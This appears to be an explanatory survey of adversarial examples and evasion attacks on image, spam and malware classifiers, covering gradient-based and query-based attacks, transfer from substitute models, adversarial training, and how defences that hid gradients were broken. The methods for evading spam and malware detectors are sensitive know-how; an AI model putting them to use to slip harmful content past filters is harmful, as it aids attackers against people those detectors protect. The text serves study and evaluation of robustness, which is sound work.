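# Adversarial examples in deep networks and the theory of evasion attacks

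## Classifiers, distances and attacks at test time

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a trained classifier gets it wrong. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into kinds of animal or emails into spam and legitimate mail. In a typical case from *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), a neural network labels a photograph of a pig an airliner after an attacker adds noise too faint for a person to see. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces research on this weakness to 2004, when the targets were spam filters. Experiments published in 2013 found it in neural networks too.

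Experimenters study adversarial examples by attacking real networks, while theorists represent a photograph as a point in a high-dimensional space and let the attacker move that point a limited distance. Both use terms that come mostly from basic machine learning and school geometry.

### Images, classifiers and the loss

A computer represents an image as a list of numbers. Most experiments on adversarial examples use one of a few public collections of labelled images, often MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, provides 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each a grid of 28 × 28 grey levels. *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, by Krizhevsky, describes 50,000 training and 10,000 test colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes such as frog, truck and airplane. ImageNet is the largest of the three. Its contest page (ImageNet, 2017)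 lists 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 categories and 50,000 validation photographs, 50 per category.

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, which give the red, green and blue values of its 1,024 pixels. Each is a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide it by 255 so that it lies between 0 and 1. The image is then a point x in a 3,072-dimensional space, and a classifier is a function that takes any such point and returns one of ten labels.

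A neural network classifies an input by computing a score for each class and returning the class with the highest score. The scores depend on the network's parameters, written θ, which often number in the millions. Training adjusts θ to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the correct label y. To compute a common loss, we turn the scores into probabilities and take minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. This loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

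The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes. In training, there is one slope for each parameter, and the training program uses it to decide which way to adjust that parameter. In the attack as Mądry and colleagues describe it, the attacker holds the parameters θ fixed and looks for a small change δ to the input that makes loss(θ, x + δ, y) as large as possible. To find it, the attacker can use the gradient with respect to the input, which for a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 slopes, one for each number in the image. A positive slope means that raising that number raises the loss, and a negative slope means that lowering it does. If the slope at some pixel's red value is 0.5, raising that value by 0.02 adds roughly 0.01 to the loss.

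The slopes describe the loss only close to the point where the attacker computed them, so a careful attacker takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Some attackers want any wrong label, while others want a particular one and push up the score of that class.

### Distances and balls

Keeping δ small requires a way to measure it. Work on images mostly uses one of two distances. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each number. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change in any single number, however many others change.

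For a given distance and an attacker's budget ε, the perturbation ball around x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x. The ball is round in ℓ2 and a box in ℓ∞, where each input value can change by up to ε independently of the others. Biggio and Roli also require every value to stay within its legal range, such as 0 to 1 for a pixel.

Suppose an attacker may change every number in a CIFAR-10 image by at most 8/255, or eight steps on the original scale of 0 to 255. That is an ℓ∞ budget of about 0.031. If all 3,072 numbers move by the full amount, the ℓ2 distance comes to

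√3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 55.4 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74.

The ℓ2 ball of radius 1.74 contains everything in that box. It also contains images outside the box, such as a copy in which one black pixel has turned white. That changes three numbers by 1 each, for an ℓ2 distance of √3, or about 1.73. An ℓ2 budget of 1.74 therefore allows either a small change to every pixel or a large change to one. The ℓ2 distance also depends on image size. Networks for ImageNet commonly take in 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, and at that size the same 8/255 per number allows an ℓ2 change of about 12.2. Interpreting a budget therefore requires knowing which distance it uses, the scale of the numbers and how many of them there are.

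Although the box is narrow, it contains about 10^3,780 different images around a single photograph, because each stored value can take 17 settings, from eight steps down to eight steps up (fewer if it starts near 0 or 255). The input gradient makes the search practical, but nobody can try every image. A failed search therefore proves little, since the attacker may have missed an image that fools the classifier.

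### The Boolean cube

Much data is discrete. For example, a simple spam filter might record only which words from a fixed list an email contains, writing 1 for each word present and 0 for each word absent. With the list "free, winner, invoice, meeting, thanks", an email that contains "free" and "winner" but none of the others becomes 11000. The set of all strings of n bits is the Boolean cube, written {0,1}^n. For n = 3, the eight strings are the corners of an ordinary cube, and each edge joins two strings that differ in one bit.

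Hamming distance counts the bits in which two strings differ. If the spammer misspells "winner" so that the filter fails to match it, and adds the word "meeting", the email becomes 10010, at Hamming distance 2 from the original. Biggio and Roli describe these two tricks as obfuscating "bad" words and adding "good" ones. Researchers who attacked linear filters, which add up a weight for each word, changed the words with the largest weights first to keep the message readable.

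On the cube, the budget is a whole number of bits, ρ, and the ball around a string x contains every string within ρ flips of it. With a list of 1,000 words and a budget of three flips, the ball contains about 167 million strings. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) treats Hamming distance as the only relevant distance on the cube. The ℓ∞ distance between any two different strings is always 1, so it does not distinguish small changes from large ones, and the ℓ2 distance is just the square root of the number of flips.

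Theorists like the Boolean cube because it is finite. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, point out that checking a classifier over a whole ball in real space would in principle mean going through infinitely many points. On the cube, the check can be completed, at least in theory, if the true labels are available. But a bit can only flip and cannot change by a small amount such as 0.03, so the cube suits spam and malware much better than photographs.

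### Why a low test error is not enough

PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning is the standard mathematical model of learning from random examples. In this model, a distribution D gives the probability of each possible input, and a target function c gives every input its true label. The learner receives examples drawn from D and labelled by c, and outputs a hypothesis h, its estimate of c. A trained network is one such hypothesis.

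The existence of a target function c is an assumption. If an email containing "free" and "meeting" could be either spam or an invitation, no function of the word list is always right. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) mostly avoids this problem by assuming the realizable setting, where some function in the class under study labels everything correctly. For photographs, c is something like a careful person's judgment, which is clear enough for a pig but much less clear for a grid of random pixels.

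The error of h is the probability that it disagrees with c on an input drawn from D:

error(h) = Pr over x drawn from D of [h(x) ≠ c(x)].

Test error, the share of held-out examples that the classifier gets wrong, estimates this number. Because both are averages, they measure the total probability of the mistakes but not where the mistakes lie.

In 1950 Richard Hamming, after whom the distance is named, described sets of bit strings such that every string outside the set is exactly one flip away from a member. For strings of 1,023 bits, such a set contains one string in every 1,024. If all strings are equally likely and a classifier is wrong only on the members of this set, its error is just under 0.1%, and a test on 10,000 random strings would find about ten mistakes. But an attacker allowed to flip a single bit can reach a mistake from every string.

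Compare a classifier that is wrong only on strings whose first ten bits are all 1. Its error is the same, one in 1,024. But now a single flip reaches a mistake only if at most one of those ten bits is 0, which holds for 11 strings in 1,024, or about 1.1%. No test on random strings could tell these two classifiers apart by their error rates, although one-bit attacks always succeed against the first and almost never against the second. (Success here means reaching a string where h and c disagree, which is one of three definitions in use.)

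Real networks need not resemble either invention. The example shows only that a classifier can perform well on average and still behave in almost any way near a given input. Training does not by itself make behaviour near an input reliable. Mądry and colleagues observe that the usual training procedure minimises expected loss over a distribution and has no term for an adversary, so they see no reason to expect robustness from it. Mądry and Kolter, in *Adversarial Robustness*, point out another problem with using the test error rate as a measure, since the inputs a system meets in use do not come from the distribution it trained on. An attacker is an extreme case, choosing inputs because the classifier fails on them.

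The choice of D also limits how far a theorem applies in practice. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) prove their results for the uniform distribution on the cube, where every string is equally likely, and they acknowledge that these results do not cover the distributions that generate images or voices. Emails are not uniform either. If each bit marks whether a word is present, a uniformly random string would typically contain about half the dictionary, and few emails do.

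### When the attacker acts, and what they know

A spammer can attack a filter during training or after it. In a poisoning attack, the spammer plants misleading examples in the data from which the filter learns. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, also counts tampering with the training labels, the model's parameters or the learning algorithm's code as poisoning. In an evasion attack, the spammer rewords the email to get it past the trained filter, without changing the filter itself. In a backdoor attack, the attacker acts at both stages, planting a pattern in the training data and later adding the same pattern to inputs that the attacker wants the model to get wrong.

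Attacks that use adversarial examples are evasion attacks. Gourdeau stresses that no adversary is present during training in this setting. The model can therefore fail even when its training data are clean and its training went as planned.

Evasion attackers differ in how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, they know everything about it, including its architecture and parameters, so they can compute the input gradient. In a black-box attack, they can only send inputs to the model and observe its outputs. Gray-box attacks fall between the two, as when an attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters.

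A black-box attacker who sees the model's scores can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and measuring how the scores change. The naive method, which changes one input value at a time, takes more than 3,000 queries to estimate one gradient for a CIFAR-10 image. If the model returns only a label, the attacker can start from an input that the model already misclassifies and move along the boundary between two labels, looking for a point closer to the original input. Better search methods have greatly reduced the number of queries needed, and recent attacks typically use fewer than 1,000, according to NIST.

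An attacker can also use few queries to the target, or none, by training a substitute model on similar data. The attacker uses the substitute's gradient to make adversarial examples, then sends them to the target. This often works because adversarial examples tend to transfer from one model to another. Biggio and Roli doubt that any attacker knows nothing about the target. Someone attacking an animal classifier, for example, knows that its inputs are pixels and that it was trained on pictures of animals, which is enough to start building a substitute.

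Researchers assume that the attacker has full knowledge, unrealistic as that may seem, because a defence may withstand a weak attack only because the attack is weak. Biggio and Roli give an example. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a detector for malicious PDF files that used a nonlinear classifier, and their most aggressive evasion strategy succeeded on only 0.025% of the malicious files. They suggested that the nonlinearity gave protection, but their attack was suited to linear classifiers. Biggio and his co-workers then developed an attack that followed the gradient of the nonlinear function, and Šrndić and Laskov later used it to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

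## The discovery that tiny changes flip predictions

Spammers were fooling email filters years before anyone tried to fool an image classifier. Many early filters used naive Bayes, a method that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. For each word on its list, the filter calculates how many times likelier the word's presence (or absence) is in spam than in legitimate mail, and takes the natural logarithm as the word's score. It adds up the scores and blocks the email if the total passes a threshold. Suppose "grammar" appears in 10% of legitimate emails and 1% of spam. Adding it to a spam email lowers the total by about 2.4, so a spammer whose email is 6 over the threshold needs to add three such words.

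*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary. Classifier gains by labelling emails correctly. Adversary gains when a spam email gets through but loses something with every change, because too much editing would leave the email unable to sell anything. If the filter ignores Adversary, Adversary's best move is to find the set of changes that brings the email's total score under the threshold with the smallest loss, and to make them if that loss is less than the gain. Finding that set can be computationally hard, but it is easy when Adversary can only add words and loses the same amount for each, because it can start with the words that look most legitimate.

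The team tried this on 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam emails that the list had received. The filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam emails, and all 481 when Adversary could add up to 20 words to each. Classifier then used a revised filter. For each incoming email, it calculated which spam emails Adversary would have turned into that exact email, and counted their probability as evidence of spam. The revised filter missed only 93 spam emails and no longer blocked the two legitimate emails that the original had blocked by mistake.

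This recovery relied on the strong assumption that each player knows the other's costs and that Classifier knows how Adversary chooses its changes. The game also failed to settle over more rounds. The words Adversary added in one round became signs of spam in the next, so Adversary dropped them, and after a round without them they looked legitimate again.

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) called the assumption that attackers have perfect knowledge unrealistic, and asked how much an attacker could achieve by experimenting on a spam filter. Their attacker can send any email to a test account and see whether the filter blocks it. The attacker starts with one blocked spam email and one legitimate email that gets through, then tries to get the spam past the filter by changing as few words as possible, without having to reconstruct the whole filter.

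Their method starts from the legitimate email, which passes the filter, and works back towards the spam. The program undoes the differences between the two emails one at a time, keeping each step if the result still passes. It then tries to replace two of the remaining differences with a single new one, and stops when neither kind of step helps. Lowd and Meek proved that against any linear filter the result needs at most twice as many changes as the best possible disguise, and that the number of test emails grows only polynomially with the number of words. They also proved that determining whether a given word ever affects the filter's output is NP-complete, so no known efficient method always works, but the attack doesn't need that information.

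They tested the method on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median disguise took 10 to 34 word changes, depending on the filter and on which words the attacker could use, and more than half of the disguises were within 17% of the optimum. The method needed a median of 9,000 test emails in the easiest setting and 261,000 in the hardest, and one run needed nearly 6.5 million. In 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the method could not start because swapping words between the two emails did not change the filter's classification.

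Both studies attacked linear filters, which give a word the same weight in every email. A nonlinear classifier can count a word as evidence of spam in one email but not in another, so a fixed list of good words may not work against it.

### Following the gradient

In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013), Biggio and colleagues showed how to attack nonlinear classifiers directly. They first specified the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. The attacker wants a malicious file to pass as legitimate, preferably by a wide margin, and may have complete or partial knowledge of the classifier. The attacker's capability is restricted by a limit on the total change and by any rules about which features can be altered.

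The classifier computes a score g(x), which is positive for files it considers malicious and negative for files it considers legitimate. Starting from a malicious file x⁰, the attacker solves

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

where d is a distance and d_max is the budget. The program takes short gradient steps that lower the score, and if a step leaves the perturbation ball, it moves the point back to the ball's surface. It stops when the score no longer falls. For a linear classifier the gradient is just the list of weights, the same at every point, and the procedure reduces to the spammers' old trick of changing the heaviest words first. For a nonlinear one, the program learns at each step which features matter at that point.

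The descent can go wrong where training data are sparse. Nothing in training has fixed the score there, so it may level off while still positive, and the attack gets stuck. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that pulls the attack towards known legitimate samples:

minimise g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h), within the same budget.

The sum runs over n legitimate samples xᵢ. The function k is large when x is close to xᵢ and fades with distance, h controls how fast it fades, and λ sets the strength of the pull. They called this term mimicry. It makes the attack take a less direct route, which usually requires more changes, but makes it less likely to get stuck.

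Their first demonstration used handwritten digits. They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that puts the widest possible margin between two classes, on 100 images to tell a 3 from a 7. The attack then changed the grey levels of a 3 by a total of 10 per step for up to 500 steps, which adds up to 5,000, or about six levels per pixel on average. Without mimicry, the classifier soon classified the image as a 7, although it only weakly resembled one. With mimicry, the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits.

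The more realistic test used a detector for malicious PDF files that counted how often each of about 100 keywords appeared in a file. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removal can corrupt a PDF. The team used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, and set each detector to raise false alarms on 0.5% of harmless ones. Adding five to ten keywords, mostly copies of a single one, was almost always enough to evade a linear SVM. Evading a nonlinear SVM took more added keywords.

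Neural networks with one hidden layer seemed much more robust than either of the other two models. But the networks' score was almost flat around most of the malicious files, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stopped early. The attack got past the networks far more often when mimicry gave it a direction, which showed that they had seemed robust largely because the attack couldn't find how to lower the score.

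Biggio and colleagues also tested an attacker who could not see inside the detector and instead used a substitute trained on 100 files that the detector had labelled. Without mimicry, the attack succeeded only slightly less often than with full knowledge. Biggio and Roli describe this as the first experiment to show that adversarial examples transfer, though they note that the substitute and the target used the same learning algorithm on different data. A survey of PDF attacks, *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), says the early gradient attacks gave the first evidence that nonlinear malware detectors are vulnerable at test time, contrary to earlier reports.

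### Invisible changes to photographs

In December 2013 Christian Szegedy and six co-workers posted *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They wanted to understand what deep networks learn, not to study spam or malware, and one of their methods was to look for the smallest change to an image that would make a network label it differently. According to Biggio and Roli, the team expected to see obvious changes to the background or to the objects in the picture.

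The experiment tested a smoothness assumption: if a network labels an image correctly, it should give the same label to every image within a small radius of it. Human vision mostly works this way, since a change too small to see does not make a dog look like a bus. Many older learning methods build in this assumption, and a network that does well on new photographs might seem to satisfy it too.

For an image x with m numbers between 0 and 1, and a chosen wrong label l, Szegedy's team wanted to solve

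minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

Here r is the change and f(x + r) is the label that the network gives to the changed image. The images labelled l do not form any simple shape, so an exact solution is out of reach. The team instead minimised

c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l),

where the loss is small when the network is confident of label l. A large value of c favours small changes, while a small value favours reaching the label. They tried different values of c in search of a small change that still produced the label they wanted. For each value they used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that estimates the curvature of a function from its recent gradients. (The fast gradient sign method, which followed about a year later, takes a single step.) The method would be exact if the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate dips. A network's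 loss is not, so the smallest change that works may be smaller than the one the search found.

The search succeeded on every image the team tried, in every network. For AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012, the distortion averaged 0.0065 over 64 images, measured as the square root of the average squared change per pixel value. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, that is typically about 1.7 steps, much less than the eight steps in the earlier CIFAR-10 example. In the published pictures, AlexNet labels a series of altered photographs "ostrich", though they look the same as the originals to a person.

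The MNIST experiments covered six smaller classifiers, including three linear ones trained with different penalties on large weights. The last column gives the share of each classifier's adversarial examples that also fooled the network with two layers of 200 units.

| Source of the changed digits | Test error | Average distortion | Errors by the 200-unit network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak penalty | 7.4% | 0.062 | 3.9% |
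| Linear, medium penalty | 9.4% | 0.10 | 27.3% |
| Linear, strong penalty | 20% | 0.14 | 47% |
| Network, two layers of 100 units | 1.6% | 0.058 | 6.6% |
| Network, two layers of 200 units | 1.5% | 0.065 | 100% |
| Network pretrained to reconstruct its inputs | 1.9% | 0.086 | 6.6% |
| Random noise | – | 0.10 | 0% |
| Random noise | – | 0.30 | 4.3% |

More accurate classifiers are not always more robust here. The linear classifier with the strong penalty misclassifies one ordinary digit in five, yet fooling it takes more than twice the distortion needed to fool the most accurate network. Changes of about the same size fool both that network and the linear classifier with the weak penalty, so the weakness is not specific to deep networks.

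For the random noise rows, the team added an independent random number, drawn from a bell curve, to each pixel. In another test, they raised the noise to a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white. The digits became hard for a person to read, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. It got none of the adversarial digits right, even though their distortion was only about one-sixteenth as large. Only a few directions of change cause this many errors, and random noise hardly ever points along one of them.

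The statistician Cosma Shalizi put an exclamation mark beside the 51% when he presented the paper to a reading group in November 2014. His slides, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, conclude that the structure of the noise must matter as well as its size. (They give the noise level as 0.1, but at that level the 200-unit network in the table makes no errors at all.)

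### Why transfer counts against overfitting

An obvious explanation is that each network overfits, learning accidents of its training examples along with the real pattern. A network with many parameters could then have small pockets of error scattered around the input space, in places that depend on its random starting weights and its training examples. If so, another network should have its pockets elsewhere, and a change tuned to the first network should affect the second no more than random noise of the same size.

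Szegedy's team tested this by splitting the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000 images and training networks on each. Two of the networks had the same design but shared no training images. Adversarial examples made for one caused an error rate of 5.9% in the other, and the reverse test gave 8.2%, while noise of about the same size caused a little over 2%. When the team enlarged the same changes to a distortion of 0.1, keeping their direction, the error rates rose to 43% and 27%. Noise of that size still caused less than 3%.

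A third network had a different design but was trained on the same half of the data as one of the other two. The enlarged changes transferred almost perfectly between the two networks that shared data, with error rates of 96% and 98%. Training data therefore matter a good deal, but networks trained on separate data still shared weaknesses, contrary to the simple overfitting explanation. These weaknesses must come from something the networks have in common, such as the patterns in handwritten digits or the way training works, though the experiment does not show which.

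Test error gives a second reason to doubt overfitting as the explanation, since overfitting normally shows up as poor performance on new examples. Shalizi noted that these networks were not overfitting "in any obvious sense" and suggested that the training set might be too sparse in a different way. Even ten million images leave large gaps in a space with so many dimensions, and ordinary training does not require the network to behave smoothly inside them. This guess fits the transfer result better than the idea of scattered accidents does, provided that networks tend to fill the gaps in similar ways.

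Szegedy's team also looked at the networks' layers. Each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most a certain factor. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, the factor is the matrix's largest singular value, also called its operator norm. Common operations between layers, such as setting negative values to zero, do not stretch distances at all. If φ(x) is the network's output and L₁ to L_K are the factors for its K layers, then

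‖φ(x + r) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K × ‖r‖.

The team's upper bounds on how much each of AlexNet's eight layers could stretch a change in its input ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is roughly 790,000. A small product would have guaranteed that a tiny change to the image could not change the output much, but a large one leaves the question open, because the direction that one layer stretches most may be one that the next layer hardly stretches. Shalizi found the bound unpersuasive as an explanation because it covers the whole input space, while the puzzle concerns what happens near particular images. The calculation does show that nothing in AlexNet's weights rules out extreme sensitivity, and that a few layers of moderate stretching could be enough to produce it.

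### Who discovered it

Histories of adversarial examples often start with Szegedy's paper. Biggio and Roli call this a misconception, though they have a stake in the matter because both worked on the 2013 PDF attacks. They point to the earlier spam attacks and to their own team's use of gradients and substitute models against nonlinear classifiers. Retraining a model on simulated attacks, which later became a leading defence for deep networks, also resembles what Dalvi and colleagues did with their spam filter.

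Most of Biggio and Roli's account is accurate. NIST credits Biggio's and Szegedy's teams with independently discovering gradient-based attacks in 2013, and credits Szegedy's with the term "adversarial examples". It also lists a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li as an early instance of evasion, although that paper dealt with malicious errors in training data, which is closer to poisoning. Biggio and Roli overstate their team's work when they say it reported the first adversarial examples on MNIST digits against nonlinear learning algorithms. The classifier in the 3-versus-7 digit experiment was linear, and the nonlinear targets were the PDF detectors.

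Biggio's attacker pushes the score as low as possible within a fixed limit on how much the input can change, while Szegedy's team fixed the wrong label and looked for the smallest change that would produce it. Biggio and Roli argue that the fixed limit is better for testing security, because a real attacker who can make larger changes will make them, and an example that barely crosses the boundary may fail against a slightly different model. The split-MNIST results support them: enlarging the changes raised the error rate on the other network from 5.9% to 43%.

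The later paper attracted much more attention than the earlier security work. ICLR (2024), the machine learning conference, made it runner-up for its first Test of Time award and credited it with helping to start the study of attacks and defences for neural networks, which is a fair description of its influence. In 2014 the earlier work was evidently not well known outside its field, since Shalizi suggested in his notes that someone should try the same attack on a support vector machine, which Biggio's team had done the year before.

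But the photographs were also stranger than anything in the spam literature. A spam filter uses only the words in an email, so adding 20 innocent words changes the evidence it uses, and anyone who opens the email can see them. The PDF detector was similarly limited, because it counted keywords and did not analyze what the file would do. AlexNet received the same pixels that a person sees, and it was among the best image classifiers built by then. Even people who knew spam evasion well had no reason to expect that a change nobody could see would turn its correct answer into "ostrich".

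Researchers soon found the opposite mismatch with human vision. The second paper in Shalizi's notes, by Nguyen and colleagues, describes images that look like static or abstract patterns to a person, but that networks trained on ImageNet label as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence.

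## How vulnerable networks are when tested with strong attacks

Szegedy's team found an adversarial example for every image they tried, but they let the size of the change vary. To compare networks, researchers set a maximum size for the change and measure robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for this measure, includes an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that classifies 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly, but 0% when an attacker may change each number in the image by up to 8/255. The best network on the list classifies 73.71% correctly under the same limit.

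A stronger attack can only lower the measured robust accuracy, so any measured value is an upper bound on the true one. For years, researchers published high values that came from weak attacks.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step computes

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, xₜ, y))].

Each step changes every number in the current image xₜ by α in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection Π then moves any number more than ε from its original value back to the limit. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a number that starts at its original value and moves the same way each time reaches the limit in four steps. The attacker usually starts from a random point in the ball, and may restart from several others and keep the best result.

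The loss has many separate peaks inside the ball, so PGD could stop at a low one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the ball, but their final losses were very similar, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. The experiment supports this but cannot rule out an isolated higher peak that none of the runs came near.

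### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues used the same attack to train more robust networks. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ with a low average loss on the training images. They replaced each image's loss with the worst loss in its perturbation ball:

minimise over θ: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ].

E is the average over images and their labels, and S is the set of changes within the budget. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem and the outer minimisation is the trainer's. In practice, the training program runs PGD against the current network on a small batch of images, adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered images, and repeats these steps with the updated network on the next batch.

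Danskin's theorem implies that adjusting θ this way lowers the worst-case loss, even though each adjustment also moves the worst point in the ball, provided that the loss is smooth and the attacker finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a real network, but the loss on attacked training images fell steadily in the experiments.

The resulting CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, against 95.2% for an ordinary network of the same design. When attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step fast gradient sign method, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20. Adversarial examples made for an ordinarily trained copy only reduced its accuracy to 86.0%. Because MNIST digits are nearly black and white, the team could allow larger changes there, up to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1. Their MNIST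 network still classified 89.3% of images correctly against PGD with 20 restarts of 100 steps each.

A small average loss over the worst points would guarantee that few attacks succeed. But PGD only estimates the worst loss, so a network that does well against it has no such guarantee. The robustness gained in training also carries over imperfectly to new images. In one experiment in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), robust accuracy on test images peaked just after the first learning-rate cut, at the 100th pass through the data, and then fell as training continued.

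### Defences that hid the gradient

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) built attacks that succeeded on 100% of images, with or without defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In defensive distillation, the defender trains one network, records the probabilities it gives to each class, and trains a second network to reproduce them. When training each network, the defender divides the class scores by a constant T before turning them into probabilities, which makes the probabilities less extreme.

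Defensive distillation had mostly made the gradient useless to attackers. During training, the second network's scores are divided by a temperature T, so it learns to produce large scores to compensate. In use, the scores are not divided. Once the correct class leads by a few hundred points, the computer rounds the probability of every other class to zero, and the gradient of the usual loss becomes zero too. Carlini and Wagner's attacks avoided this problem by using the scores instead of the probabilities. The neural networks in Biggio's 2013 PDF tests had seemed robust for a similar reason.

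In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed to resist white-box attacks without offering a proof. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients. Their new attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one partly.

Some of these defences cleaned up the image before classifying it, using an operation such as rounding that has no useful gradient. Because the cleaned image is close to the original, the attackers ran the cleaning step as usual but computed the gradient as if it had changed nothing. This gradient is slightly wrong but good enough over many steps. Against defences that altered the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. A few defences passed the image through a long repair loop, which tends to make gradients vanish or explode. The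 attackers skipped the loop by searching only among images it would leave unchanged.

The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. Mądry's network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Athalye's attacks. The other kept 15%, although the perturbations allowed against it were only about half as large.

The paper also gives warning signs that a defence has blocked the attack without removing the adversarial examples. One is that a one-step attack beats one with many steps, and another is that an attacker without access to the model beats one who has it. A third is that an attack with no limit on how much it can change the picture succeeds less than 100% of the time. Any such attack should always succeed, since the attacker can replace the whole picture.

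### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Athalye and colleagues had to design attacks for individual defences, which takes skill and time. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that runs without tuning. Each attack runs only on the images for which the earlier ones found no adversarial example.

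The first attack is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps as wide as the box and halves them when progress slows, for instance when fewer than three-quarters of recent steps have raised the loss. After each halving, it resumes from the best image so far.

The second uses the same procedure with a different loss. In its basic form this is

−(z_y − z_other) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

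where z_y is the score of the correct class, z_other is the highest score among the other classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves the ratio unchanged, so a network cannot flatten this loss just by producing huge scores. Croce and Hein demonstrated the problem on a published defence whose gradients were almost all zero. PGD with the usual loss was ineffective against it until they divided the scores by a constant, which changes none of the network's answers.

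The third attack searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, makes up to 5,000 queries per image and uses no gradients, so it can succeed against defences that make gradients uninformative.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 classifiers. They called AutoAttack a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

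RobustBench applies AutoAttack to every entry at fixed perturbation budgets. It excludes classifiers with zero gradients, random behaviour or an optimisation loop, because no standard attack tests these reliably (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020). This rules out some genuine defences as well as those that merely obstruct the attacker. The leaderboard also records any outside attack that outperforms AutoAttack.

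A 2021 defence added a component called a neural ODE to an existing adversarially trained network. The defended network had 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but only 64.20% when testers used adversarial examples made against the original network. This was lower than the original network's own accuracy under attack, which was 66.56%.

### The current figures

In September 2026, AutoAttack was still the standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). The table gives results for the ℓ∞ distance.

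| Data and budget | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best on the leaderboard | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Best on the leaderboard | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Average of 30 robust networks | 73.12% | 46.69% |

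The CIFAR rows come from RobustBench. CIFAR-100 has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. The ImageNet row comes from Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares the leaderboard's entries with ordinary networks.

Mądry's result has held up well. His team measured 45.8% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD in 2017, and the version on the leaderboard has 44.04% under AutoAttack. The older attack therefore gave a close estimate for an adversarially trained network, and the large corrections mostly affected other defences.

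Progress since then has come largely from more training images. The CIFAR-10 record stood at about 66% in 2020 and 2021, and passed 70% in 2023 with a network trained on 50 million extra images from a generative model. (The theory of sample complexity studies why robust learning might need so much data.) The current record dates from 2024, and Bunzel's July 2026 count of 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks includes none published after that year.

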